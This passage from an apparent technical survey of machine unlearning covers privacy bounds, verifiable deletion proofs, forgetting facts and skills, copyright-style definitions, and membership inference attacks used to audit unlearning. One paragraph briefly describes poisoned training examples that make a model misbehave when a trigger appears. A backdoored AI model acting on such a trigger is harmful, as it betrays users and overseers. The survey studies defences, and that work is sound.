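The number of runs limits how large a leak this method can demonstrate. With five models of each kind, even an attack that makes no errors gives limits of 47.8% for p and 52.2% for q, which imply no positive lower bound on ε. An attack that makes no errors on 1,000 models of each kind gives a lower bound of 5.6, and on 100,000 of each it gives 10.2.

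### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack gives a lower bound on ε, but a failed one gives no upper bound, because the definition covers every possible set of models and the attack tests only one. Suppose an unlearned model behaves exactly like a retrained one unless someone enters a particular 128-bit password, in which case it outputs Alice's record. A million ordinary questions would almost certainly reveal no difference. That result would bound the success rate of an attacker who asks those questions, but not of one who knows the password.

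Tramèr and colleagues likewise note that if their chosen image had failed to expose the bug, another image might still have done so.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, applied this type of audit to unlearning. They divided a pool of examples into groups, trained a model on a random half of the groups and then unlearned that half. An attacker who knew the initial parameters and the order of the training data then tried to guess from the unlearned model which groups had been used in training. If unlearning satisfies an (ε, 0) bound, any two models produced this way are within 2ε of each other, because each is within ε of the same reference model. The attacker's accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on ε. Testing many groups at once gives the auditor much more evidence from each run.

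On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fine-tuning on the retain set gave a lower bound on ε of 81.5. This bound is for deleting about 2,250 images together, so by group privacy an ε of 0.036 per image could be enough to produce it. A Newton-style method gave a lower bound of 142.5. Its certificate assumes a convex loss, but the network's loss was not convex.

For a certified method based on noisy training, the measured lower bound on ε was close to zero, even when the certificate allowed an ε of 100,000. This is consistent with the certificate but hardly supports it, since such a large ε would permit almost any leak. The attack may have been too weak, or the true ε may have been far below the certified bound. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found smaller gaps between the certified and measured values for simple convex models.

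### Proving that the operator ran the procedure

Repeated trials test an algorithm, but they don't show that an operator used it for Alice's request. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel et al., 2025) therefore requires the operator to prove which computation it ran. The assumed attacker is a dishonest operator that might skip deletion to save computation or keep a more accurate model.

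The operator and users first agree on functions for initialising, training and unlearning the model. All randomness comes from a fixed seed, so each function has only one correct output for a given input. The operator keeps a list of current training records and a list of deleted ones, with each record stored as a hash, a short fingerprint that no two inputs can feasibly be found to share. A round of deletion has four steps.

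1. The operator runs the agreed unlearning function and moves the requested records from the training list to the deleted list.
2. It publishes a commitment, consisting of hashes of the new model, the stored state and both lists. It cannot later claim that different data lay behind these hashes.
3. It publishes a SNARK, a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct. The proof establishes that the new model follows from the previous commitment, that no record is on both lists and that the operator has removed nothing from the deleted list.
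4. It sends Alice a proof that her record is on the deleted list. Since the lists cannot overlap, her record is not on the training list.

When the operator adds data, it publishes a similar proof of training. Without these proofs, the operator could delete Alice's record in one round and put it back in the next.

In the security game, the attacker plays the operator and outputs a complete history of commitments and proofs. A second algorithm, the extractor, receives the attacker's inputs and random choices and must output the datasets behind the commitments. The attacker wins if every proof passes, a record was deleted in round k, and the same record is in the dataset in some later round. The protocol is secure if every polynomial-time attacker has an extractor for which the attacker's probability of winning is negligible.

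The extractor is needed because a hash alone doesn't show that the operator knows any dataset that matches it. If the SNARK is secure, an operator who can produce valid proofs must know the data. To win, the operator would then have to prove something false or find two inputs with the same hash.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol on linear regression with 100 records of ten features each. Proving the initial training took 4 minutes 32 seconds. They then deleted ten records using three methods:

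| Unlearning method | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Raising the loss on deleted records | 53 s | 20 s |

The proof for an individual user took less than a second. The training proof took over 24 minutes for a neural network with four hidden neurons and only about 50 parameters, so the protocol is far from practical for large models. Another version of the proof system reduces verification time to under a second but takes about 34 minutes to prove the training of the regression model.

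### What the proof leaves open

The game does not test whether the model still depends on the deleted record. If the agreed unlearning function returned the model unchanged, the operator could move Alice's record to the deleted list and give a valid proof. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave it to the parties to agree on a meaningful function. One of their examples, amnesiac unlearning, is among the methods whose output Brimhall and colleagues could distinguish from a retrained model.

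The protocol also treats records as different if their hashes differ. Changing one pixel of Alice's photograph, or storing it under another user's name, creates a new record that the operator may keep. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, warn that such near-copies can preserve a deleted example's influence even if the operator retrains correctly. They propose a proof that measures how similar the remaining examples' gradients are to the deleted one's. The proof can identify suspicious records, but someone still has to decide whether they are Alice's or another person's legitimate data.

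Wang and colleagues also object that proofs of computation do not prevent forging if the operator can choose the batches. *ZK-APEX* (2025) makes the same criticism of Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol. The fixed seed limits this attack because it determines every batch, so the operator cannot replace batches individually. But an operator who chooses the seed could try many seeds. Wang and colleagues instead select batches with a verifiable random function, whose output the operator can prove but not control.

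The protocol cannot rule out secret copies either. The operator could carry out the deletion correctly and still answer users' questions with the original model. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest adding proofs that each answer comes from the latest committed model. These proofs would prevent the substitution but would not reveal files the operator keeps elsewhere.

Most other definitions of unlearning assume an honest operator and an outside observer who tries to learn about the deleted data. Protecting against a dishonest operator doesn't protect against this observer, or vice versa. For example, a proof that the operator correctly subtracted Alice's 7 from the published sum would not stop a differencing attack.

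To combine the two kinds of protection by proving that it ran a method with certified removal, an operator would need a random seed that it cannot choose and observers cannot see. The certificate assumes that the noise is secret, but the protocol places the seed in its public parameters, so an observer could recompute the noise and subtract it from the model.

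## Forgetting a fact or a skill when there is no forget set

A proof of deletion can identify a record by its hash. But people also ask developers to make a language model forget a song, a person or a way of making a weapon, without specifying any training examples. Somebody then has to decide which examples belong in the forget set before anyone can compare the model with one retrained without them.

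### From a request to a forget set

A well-known text rarely appears in only one document. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched a training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Runs of five or more words from the corpus covered 94.2% of the song, and the matches came from at least 147 documents. The lyrics also turned up in a Python file and a sandwich review. An operator who deleted only the lyrics pages would miss most of these matches.

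Deleting every match would remove too much. About 20% of the words in The Weeknd's song "Red Terror" are in seven-word sequences that also appear in a corpus collected before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

A fact can also remain in a model when no document states it. If one page gives Alice's age in 2020 and another gives her birthday, the model can work out her date of birth. Skills are even harder to remove. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer can retrain without a particular paper on designing viruses, but cannot delete a general concept such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. A model may piece that concept together from many harmless sources.

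When a request names a fact or skill instead of training examples, researchers often change the meaning of "forget set". Li and colleagues first define unlearning by comparison with retraining, then take the forget set to be the model's knowledge about chosen people or places. That knowledge is not a subset of the training data, so the definition no longer specifies which data to retrain on. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that researchers usually turn a request about a person or book into a set of related text samples. The result then depends on which samples the researchers choose.

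### Deleted text that a retrained model still completes

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining a model without a text removes its knowledge of that text. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and collected about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them.

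One of these passages defines dyslexia as a learning disability that is "neurological in origin". The retrained model was not trained on that exact passage, but it continued the definition word for word, presumably because other pages contain the same definition in slightly different surrounding text. Liu and colleagues randomly chose a few passages that the model could still complete, searched for near-copies, and found some for each passage.

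If the deleted passages are the forget set, this model is the retrained model, so it meets the retraining standard perfectly even though it can still produce the text. A model can also fail the standard after losing the text. If the operator deletes every page about dyslexia and retrains, the new model may no longer be able to give the definition. But it will also lack other information about dyslexia that a model retrained without the one passage would have, so it fails the standard when that passage is the forget set.

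Liu and colleagues tried a stricter filter that deleted every stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with any of the passages. The retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, but the filter removed 31% of the training data.

Matching runs of tokens is unreliable even for finding copies. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that their models had very probably not been trained on and made many copies of each, replacing about half the tokens in every copy with random ones. A model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on these copies, completed the original word for word, even though a filter that looked for long matching runs would have found nothing to delete.

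### Bounding the probability of revealing an answer

If the aim is for a model not to reveal something, a definition can state this directly. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, list the pieces of knowledge k to be forgotten and require, for every prompt x,

Pr[the answer to x reveals k] ≤ ε,

while the model's other capabilities stay about the same. Here ε is an ordinary probability, unlike the ε of differential privacy.

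"Every prompt" covers indirect questions. In one example, a model has to forget that the father of an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, is a civil engineer. Some methods change the answer when the question names the author, but still reveal the father's job when the question refers to "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books".

But a model that has no information about the fact can fail this definition. Asked whether the father is a civil engineer, it may answer "yes" half the time, which would violate the bound with ε = 0.01. Meanwhile, a model that has learned the fact can meet the bound by always refusing to answer. The bound should therefore depend on how often a model without that information would give the same answer.

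Some prompts also contain the answer. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that asks a model to print a text and then includes the whole text. Any model that can follow instructions will print it. Excluding such prompts is difficult because a prompt may supply only part of the answer. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who enters someone's address and demographic details, and a model that infers the person's health from those details and from what it learned about similar people.

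Even if ε is small for one answer, the risk over many answers may not be. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of revealing the fact, 100 answers reveal it at least once with probability 63%, although the attacker still has to recognise the correct one. Jha and colleagues use a version of the bound for exact text. They multiply the model's probabilities for the successive tokens of a passage and call the passage extractable if the product is at least 0.001. Twenty tokens with probability 0.7 each give 0.0008, just below the threshold, but someone who samples 1,000 continuations has a 55% chance of getting the passage.

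Even a bound that holds for every prompt can still leave the facts in the model, because it limits only what the system outputs. Kim and colleagues' own method leaves the original model unchanged and adds a corrector that looks up the forbidden facts in a database and then rewrites answers. This may be enough for a chatbot that users reach through a company's server, but anyone who obtains the whole system gets both the original model and the database.

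Some papers state goals stronger than their attacker model can test. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) aims for a model that retains no information from the forget set, but its attacker can only send plain questions in various formats.

### Matching a model's uncertainty

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, compare the model with one that never learned the fact. They write a fact F as a subject X, a relation R and an object Y, for example "Wilhelm Wattenbach", "born in" and "Rantzau". Unlearning succeeds if

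H(Y | X, R; training on D) ≈ H(Y | X, R; training on D without F),

where the left side refers to the model after unlearning. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer.

This definition accepts a model that is ignorant but sometimes guesses correctly. However, entropy ignores which answer has which probability. Consider these two models:

| Birthplace | Never taught the fact | Still knows the fact |
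|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Berlin | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rantzau (correct) | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both models' answers have an entropy of 1.16 bits, so the second model passes even though it gives the correct answer seven times as often as the first. Comparing the probabilities directly would fix this.

Sun and colleagues want to exclude obfuscation, in which a developer hides a fact by teaching the model false alternatives. They argue that obfuscation moves probability onto a limited number of wrong answers and so leaves the entropy too low. This is often true, but a developer who uses enough alternatives could reach any entropy the definition requires.

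Their own method trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. With three options, that gives 1.58 bits, more than the 1.16 bits of the ignorant model in the table. A person who has never heard of Wattenbach might still guess a German-speaking city from the name, and so might a model. Equal probabilities can therefore be a sign that the developer has altered the model.

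The researchers also treat refusal as a sign of unlearning, reasoning that a model that doesn't make things up will refuse to answer when it lacks information. But they adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to describe the person, so the refusals are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Building the reference model still requires a forget set. Removing F from a list of facts is easy, but removing it from a collection of documents requires finding every passage that states or implies it. If some remain, the reference model will also assign nearly all its probability to the answer.

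### Relearning convergence delay

A relearning test trains the unlearned model further to see how quickly the removed knowledge returns. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure this with a single number. Let Φ(θ, F) be the error of a model with parameters θ on the forget set, θ(t) the parameters after training on F for time t, and θ* the best parameters for F. The relearning convergence delay is

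RCD(θ) = ∫₀^∞ [Φ(θ(t), F) − Φ(θ*, F)] dt.

This is the total excess error during relearning. In practice they add up the excess error over a fixed number of training steps.

If the excess error starts at 1 and halves at every step, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it falls by only 10% per step instead, the total is 10. The measure therefore distinguishes between two models that do equally badly at first when one recovers much faster.

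The delay also combines the starting error with the speed of recovery. A model that starts with an excess error of 5 and halves it at every step also has a delay of 10, but after five steps its excess error is 0.16, compared with 0.59 for the slower learner. Raising the starting error can therefore increase the delay without making relearning slow. For a similar reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at points where they have nearly equal accuracy on the forget set before relearning.

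Tran and Woo make strong assumptions for their theory. Training must reach the best parameters from any starting point, and the condition number, the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its least, must never rise during training. Their main bound also needs a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. For gradient descent with a suitable step size, they prove

0 ≤ RCD(θ) ≤ (condition number) × (starting excess loss).

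To increase both factors on the right, the unlearning method raises the loss on the forget set and mixes random noise into the parameters.

But this is an upper bound on the delay, and a developer who wants to slow relearning needs a lower bound. For example, a quadratic loss with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other has a condition number of 100. If the unlearned model is wrong only in the steep direction, one step corrects it, and the delay equals the starting excess loss. If it is wrong only in the flat direction, the delay is about 50 times that. The bound is the same in both cases, so increasing it does not guarantee a longer delay.

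Their claim that the error from stopping after K steps is at most of order e^(−K) also fails along the flat direction. The excess loss there shrinks by only about 2% per step, so stopping after 100 steps leaves out 13% of the total.

The delay also depends on the training algorithm. An attacker can use a different optimiser or learning rate, so a long delay under gradient descent does not rule out a faster attack. An attacker who trains on the forget set must already have it, so a more relevant test is to train the model on some facts about a topic and question it about others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses accuracy on such held-out questions to measure how much knowledge has come back.

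### Which model should set the relearning cost?

Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better and name no reference model, so their definition has no point at which the delay is long enough. A network damaged so badly that it can never learn the forget set has an infinite delay, but that doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge in the same way as a model trained without the data.

A definition with a reference could let C(M) be the least further training any permitted attacker needs to bring model M to a chosen accuracy on held-out questions. The unlearned model would pass if

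C(unlearned model) ≥ C(reference model).

An untrained network is a poor reference. A useful language model has already learned grammar and much else, so it learns a new article far more quickly than a network with random parameters. Even a model retrained without the article would fail the comparison. To make a model pass, a developer would have to remove general knowledge that helps it learn almost anything.

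The retrained model avoids this, and Yoon and colleagues recommend it as the comparison for recovery tests. If benign fine-tuning restores the knowledge in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, some influence of the forget set remains. But if the knowledge also appears in the retain set, the retrained model already has it and C is zero, so any unlearned model passes. For a dangerous skill, a better reference would be a model trained without any material on the topic, though someone would have to decide how much biology or chemistry counts as such material.

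The choice is easier for knowledge added by fine-tuning, because the developer may still have the model from before fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) defines forgetting as scoring below a threshold on the target knowledge, and also measures how much the score on other knowledge drops. Going back to the earlier model meets the threshold with no such drop. For knowledge from the original training, the paper proves under certain assumptions that some drop is unavoidable. An unlearning method that works well on recently added facts may therefore do worse on older ones.

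### Can a simulator replace the missing forget set?

A simulation-based definition would say that whatever an attacker extracts from the unlearned model, someone could obtain at similar cost from a model without the knowledge. Let M′ be the unlearned model, M₀ the reference model, z everything the attacker knows beforehand, and K the secret. For every attacker A there would have to be a simulator S, at most c times as expensive to run, such that

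Pr[A(M′, z) outputs K] ≤ e^ε · Pr[S(M₀, z) outputs K] + δ.

This handles several of the earlier problems. The simulator also has any answer contained in the prompt, and it can guess whenever the attacker can. If the attacker fine-tunes M′ on related documents, the simulator may fine-tune M₀ on them with a similar amount of computation and data. For a random four-digit code, the simulator succeeds with probability 1/10,000, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 the attacker's chance is at most about 0.011%.

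The condition works for a random code because the simulator must be fixed before the code is drawn. If K is a single known fact, a simulator's program can contain it, and every model passes. This is a serious problem for dangerous skills. The steps for making a particular toxin do not vary at random, so there is always some short program that prints them.

One could instead require the simulator to be the attacker itself, run on M₀. But an attacker who already knows the fact could look for some harmless difference between M′ and M₀ and print the fact only when given M′. It would then violate the definition even if M′ revealed nothing about the fact. To rule out every such attacker, the two models would have to be almost indistinguishable, which is a much stronger requirement than removing one fact.

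### Near access-freeness

The nearest published definitions come from research on copyright. Vyas and colleagues want a model trained on a copyrighted work C to be about as unlikely to reproduce it as a "safe" model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work C and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

Vyas and colleagues also allow other measures of the difference between the two models. If the safe model would produce a given long passage with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then with k = 10 the protected model produces it with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰. If the safe model guesses a four-digit code once in 10,000 attempts, the same k allows the protected model to produce it about 10% of the time. It also allows the protected model to answer a yes-or-no question correctly every time. They accept this because a leak of a few bits,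 though it can violate someone's privacy, is unlikely to infringe copyright.

The definition covers only outputs, so a model could meet it even if its parameters contained the entire training set. Vyas and colleagues present this as a difference from differential privacy. To meet the definition, they split the data so that each protected work is in only one half, train a model on each half, and combine the two models so that an output is likely only if both make it likely. This method depends on removing duplicates, and a fact that appears in 147 documents would almost certainly be in both halves.

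Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that the definition does not prevent copying across many prompts. Suppose the safe model answers with a fair coin flip. With k = 0.1, the protected model can give the correct value of one secret bit with probability 53.6%. A user who asks 10,000 times and takes the majority answer will almost certainly get the bit, and can repeat this for every bit of the dataset. Cohen also shows that the combined model can reproduce a work verbatim from a prompt that contains only the work's ideas. Here k depends on the prompt and can be too large to limit copying.

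Cohen's replacement considers everything a user does with the model. In the reference world, called the "clean room", the same user works with a model trained without a given work or anything derived from it. Roughly, a user is β-blameless if, whichever work is removed, the user copies it in the clean room with probability at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies a protected work in the real world with probability at most κ.

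Differential privacy gives this guarantee if no two training items derive from the same protected work. The risk κ is then about e^ε · β · N, where N is the number of protected works behind the training data. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, keeping κ at 10% requires β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (Cohen gives about 10⁻⁶, which does not follow from the formula.)

This comes close to the simulation-based condition, since it allows any number of prompts and any prior knowledge. It also shares the weakness of using the attacker as its own simulator. For example, a user who owns a copy of a poem could decide to write it out only if the model shows some harmless trace of having trained on it. That user never copies the poem in the clean room but may always do so in the real world.

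Neither definition fits the unlearning of facts or skills. Under both, users can see the model's outputs but not its parameters, so neither covers fine-tuning. Neither compares how much work an attacker has to do. Both also protect only the wording of a work, whereas someone who wants a model to forget a weapon design cares about the ideas. No published simulation-based definition appears to fill this gap.

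### What should the word "unlearning" cover?

Yoon and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for matching a retrained model, so they propose other names for most of these aims. They would call lowering the probability of certain outputs "suppression", making a model unreliable on a topic "obfuscation", and replacing one answer with another "editing".

Their main reason is that "unlearning" now implies different guarantees. Someone who reads that a model has "unlearned" hazardous chemistry cannot tell whether it resembles a model retrained without certain data or just declines to answer. They also argue that the other aims depend on policy. Forgetting Stephen King could mean forgetting his life, his novels or the films based on them, and forgetting how to make a bomb could extend to ordinary chemistry.

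Their definition works well for poisoned training data. An attacker may plant examples that make a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. There may be no text to suppress, but a model retrained without those examples doesn't misbehave when the trigger appears, so the developer can compare the two models to learn what to look for.

One argument for the broader use of "unlearning" is that many requests are about exposure. Someone whose address a chatbot reveals may not care which documents it came from. Qiu and colleagues restate the goal as a model that no longer memorises the content to be forgotten but preserves everything else. By that standard, Liu and colleagues' retrained model has failed to unlearn the definition of dyslexia, even though it never saw the deleted passage. Bogen and colleagues report that people already use "unlearning" for both removing data and suppressing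 outputs, though they think suppression methods have more in common with alignment, the training of models to behave as intended.

Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each came with a stated guarantee and baseline. This seems the better solution, because their contrast between an objective forget set and a subjective policy is weaker than they suggest. It also takes judgement to choose which copies of a song to delete, or to decide whether a person's request covers photographs with them in the background. Retraining gives a fixed standard only after somebody has made those choices.

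Their proposed names also leave out an important aim. A developer who releases a model's parameters may want to prevent anyone from recovering a weapon-making skill with a reasonable amount of work. Neither suppression nor matching a retrained model guarantees this. The developer would need to specify how much work recovery should take and which model the attacker starts from.

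## Membership inference tests read as security games

Most unlearning methods for neural networks lack a proof, so researchers usually judge them by membership inference. An attacker receives an example and tries to tell from the unlearned model whether the example was in the forget set or never in the training data.

### The usual test as a game

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, wrote this test as a game with four steps.

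1. The challenger draws a random training set, trains the original model, chooses a forget set and runs the unlearning algorithm.
2. It flips a coin. For heads it picks an example from the forget set, and for tails an example that was never in the training set.
3. It gives the attacker the example and the unlearned model.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

The attacker knows both algorithms and where the data comes from. It can therefore practise on "shadow models", which it trains and unlearns itself.

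In the game of Brimhall and colleagues, the attacker chooses the data, has the original model and inspects the parameters of both candidate models. In the membership inference game, the attacker sees one model, released after the deletion, and judges one example. The attacks researchers run use only the model's output for that example. The challenger chooses all the data, and the reported success rate is an average over its random choices. Hayes and colleagues note that the attacker could choose the data instead, but they wanted to study datasets that produce useful models.

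An attack's average accuracy can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack recognises 10 of 200 forgotten examples with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. On an equal mix of forgotten and unseen examples, it is right 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance, even though the people behind the ten recognised examples have no protection.

### Why the lowest attack score is the wrong target

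Models usually have lower loss on their training examples than on new ones, so many attacks classify an example as a member if its loss is low. A developer can defeat such an attack by raising the loss on the forget set. But if the loss rises above what is normal for unseen data, the attack tends to be wrong more than half the time. An attack that is right only 30% of the time is still useful, because reversing its answers gives 70% accuracy.

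Hayes and colleagues saw this overshoot in PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers and 300 invented ones, made up of random strings, private facts about fictional people, and false answers. They then tried to remove one group at a time by training the model further on the rest. The random strings were hardest to recognise after two passes over the data. After ten passes, the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning, which they attribute to the model's extremely large losses on the strings.

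The algorithm also stopped updating on each string once the model assigned it as low a probability as a model that had never seen it would. The losses on many of these strings kept rising anyway, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

The proper target is the score that the same attack gets on a retrained model. This score need not be 50%, because the forgotten examples may differ from the unseen ones in ways unrelated to training. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between an attack's accuracy on unlearned and retrained models. Even with 500 models of each kind, the confidence intervals were too wide to support strong claims about how the methods compared.

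### Attacks fitted to each example

The simplest attacks apply the same rule to every example. Suppose a model gives the correct label of one photograph a probability of 0.95 if it was trained on the photograph and then unlearned it, and 0.90 if it was never trained on it. For a more unusual photograph, the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30. No single cut-off separates both pairs, so the best one is right 75% of the time. With 100 photographs whose pairs of values do not overlap, the best single cut-off is right 50.5% of the time, while an attacker who uses a separate cut-off for each photograph is always right.

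Hayes and colleagues built an attack of this second kind, U-LiRA, by adapting an earlier likelihood-ratio attack to unlearning. For each example, the attacker prepares some shadow models that learned and then unlearned it, and others that never saw it. From each model it records the score o = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. It fits a normal distribution to each group of scores and then computes, for the model under attack,

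Pr[forgotten] = N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) / (N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(o; μ₀, σ₀²)),

where N is the normal density, μ₁ and σ₁ describe the models that forgot the example, and μ₀ and σ₀ those that never saw it. If the means are 3 and 1, both standard deviations are 1, and the model under attack scores 2.5, the attacker is 73% sure that the example was in the forget set.

The main experiment used 256 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each unlearning method was run on every classifier with 40 forget sets of 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. Half of these served as shadow models and half as targets.

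Without unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population-wide attack were both right more than 78% of the time. Against the two strongest unlearning methods, the population-wide attack's accuracy fell below 55%, while U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large. One of these methods, SCRUB, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. The other fine-tunes on the retain set while driving many parameters towards zero. The population-wide attack did worse despite having an advantage, since it learned from outputs of the model under attack, while U-LiRA learned from separate shadow models.

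The averages also hid the fact that every method made some forgotten images easier to identify as training data than they had been before unlearning. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set, also made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the extra training on the retain set causes overfitting.

A test on a single unlearned model may pass or fail by chance. In one experiment on a single image, 100 unlearned models differed only in the order of their training batches. U-LiRA gave the wrong answer for ten of them, although the average probability it assigned to the correct answer was above 0.9.

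The language-model results are harder to interpret. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private facts and the false answers. But the comparison models had never gone through unlearning, so the attack may partly have detected side effects of the procedure. The image experiment avoided this problem because its comparison models had unlearned other images. The language experiment also had only ten target models of each kind.

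### What has followed

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* argues that U-LiRA still understates the risk because it tests randomly chosen examples. The paper's own attack, RULI, concentrates on examples that models tend to memorise. Against a method based on gradient ascent, RULI identified at least 20% of forgotten examples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54% of forgotten seven-word sequences from Wikipedia text, while misclassifying only 1% of unseen examples. Average accuracy, the usual summary, would make this leak look small, because identifying 20% at that error rate gives an average accuracy of only 59.5%.

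The paper also separates two attacks that earlier tests had merged. In the first, the attacker tries to tell from the unlearned model whether an example was in the forget set. In the second, the attacker tries to tell whether the output for an example came from an unlearned model or a retrained one. The second attack needs retrained models for comparison, so the paper assigns it to an honest developer checking its own method.

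Simpler attacks remain in use because U-LiRA requires more compute. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on them because, in the results of Hayes and colleagues, they usually ranked methods in the same order as U-LiRA. That is a fair reason to use them for comparing methods, but a correct ranking does not show how much even the best method leaks. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses U-LiRA, with 128 shadow models and 128 targets, and describes it as the strongest attack on individual examples so far.

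### Estimating ε in the 2023 competition

The organisers of an unlearning competition at NeurIPS 2023 tried to measure ε itself. Nearly 1,200 teams submitted algorithms for a classifier that estimates people's ages from photographs. Each algorithm had to remove about 2% of the training data in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

As Triantafillou and colleagues describe, the organisers ran each submission 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For every forgotten photograph they recorded the score o from each model and looked for one or two cut-offs that best separated the two groups. Let a be the share of retrained models that a cut-off mistakes for unlearned ones, and b the share of unlearned models it mistakes for retrained ones. The estimate for that photograph is the largest value, over all the cut-offs, of

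ε̂ = max{ ln((1 − δ − a)/b), ln((1 − δ − b)/a) }.

With a = 10%, b = 30% and a negligible δ, this gives 1.95. A photograph earns full points if ε̂ is below 0.5, and each further step of 0.5 halves the points, so this photograph would earn an eighth of them. The organisers averaged the points over the forget set and multiplied the average by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to the retrained model's, on both the retain set and the test data.

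This test is closer to the definition of certified removal than the usual one because it compares unlearned models with retrained ones. It still differs from that definition in several ways.

- The definition must hold for every dataset and every forget set, but the competition fixed both.
- ε depends on the worst case, but the score is an average. If 90% of photographs earn full points and the other 10% separate the two kinds of model perfectly, the method gets 90% of the marks even though no finite ε holds. The organisers considered using the largest ε̂ but found that many methods looked alike in the worst case.
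- ε̂ is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It can be too low because the attack sees one number per photograph, and too high because the organisers chose the cut-off on the same models they used to evaluate it. If four unlearned models and one retrained model lie beyond an extreme cut-off, ε̂ is already about 1.4. Five models taken from the end of two identical distributions split this way roughly one time in six.
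- All 512 runs started from the same original model. A method with little randomness then produces 512 similar models, which look unlike the varied retrained ones even if the method would match their distribution when started from many originals. The organisers later found that this setup had underrated one of the leading entries.

After the competition, the evaluation was repeated with new original models. Several entries beat the existing methods, though developers had tuned the entries to this score. The entry that scored best on forgetting removed 99% of the network's weights and lost the most accuracy. Some photographs had a high ε̂ under all twelve methods tested.

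The score is still in use. *When unlearning is free* (2025) compares models trained with and without low-influence examples and finds no discernible difference in forgetting quality. Since the score is an average, there could still be a large difference for a few examples.

Triantafillou and colleagues also point out that such an evaluation takes far more computation than retraining once. An operator who evaluates a method on one dataset has to hope that the result carries over to the next, and it may not. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested gradient ascent on the forget set, followed by training on the retain set, and obtained a lower bound on ε of 79.5 for images but only 0.17 for a model trained on Shakespeare's plays.

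### The forget-or-test game and swapped splits

*A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025), the published version of their earlier preprint, defines a game in which retraining always gets a perfect score. The challenger randomly splits the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the forget and test sets equal in size. It trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The attacker receives the unlearned model and a source of examples drawn entirely from either the forget set or the test set, and guesses which set it is.

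For an attacker A, the advantage is the difference between two probabilities, averaged over all splits s:

Adv(A) = | average over s of ( Pr[A answers "test" | forget examples] − Pr[A answers "test" | test examples] ) |.

An attacker's advantage is 0 if it guesses blindly and 1 if it is always right. The unlearning quality is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient attacker can achieve.

Running every split is infeasible, so Tu and colleagues use two, with the forget and test sets exchanged. Their example has six records, A to F, and an attack that wrongly labels A, E and F "forgotten" when given a retrained model. If A, B and C are the forget set, the attack flags one of the three forgotten records and two of the three test records, a difference in rates of −1/3. After the exchange, D, E and F are the forget set. The retain set has not changed, so retraining gives the same distribution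 of models and the attack flags the same records. The difference is now +1/3, and the average is zero. The differences cancel for any attack, because each record is in the forget set once and the test set once.

An imperfect method breaks the symmetry. Suppose it leaves traces that make the attack flag B when B has been forgotten but not when B was in the test set. The attack's average advantage is then 1/6. Subtracting the attack's accuracy on a retrained model from its accuracy on the unlearned model is not a reliable substitute, because the difference is zero when the forget set is D, E and F.

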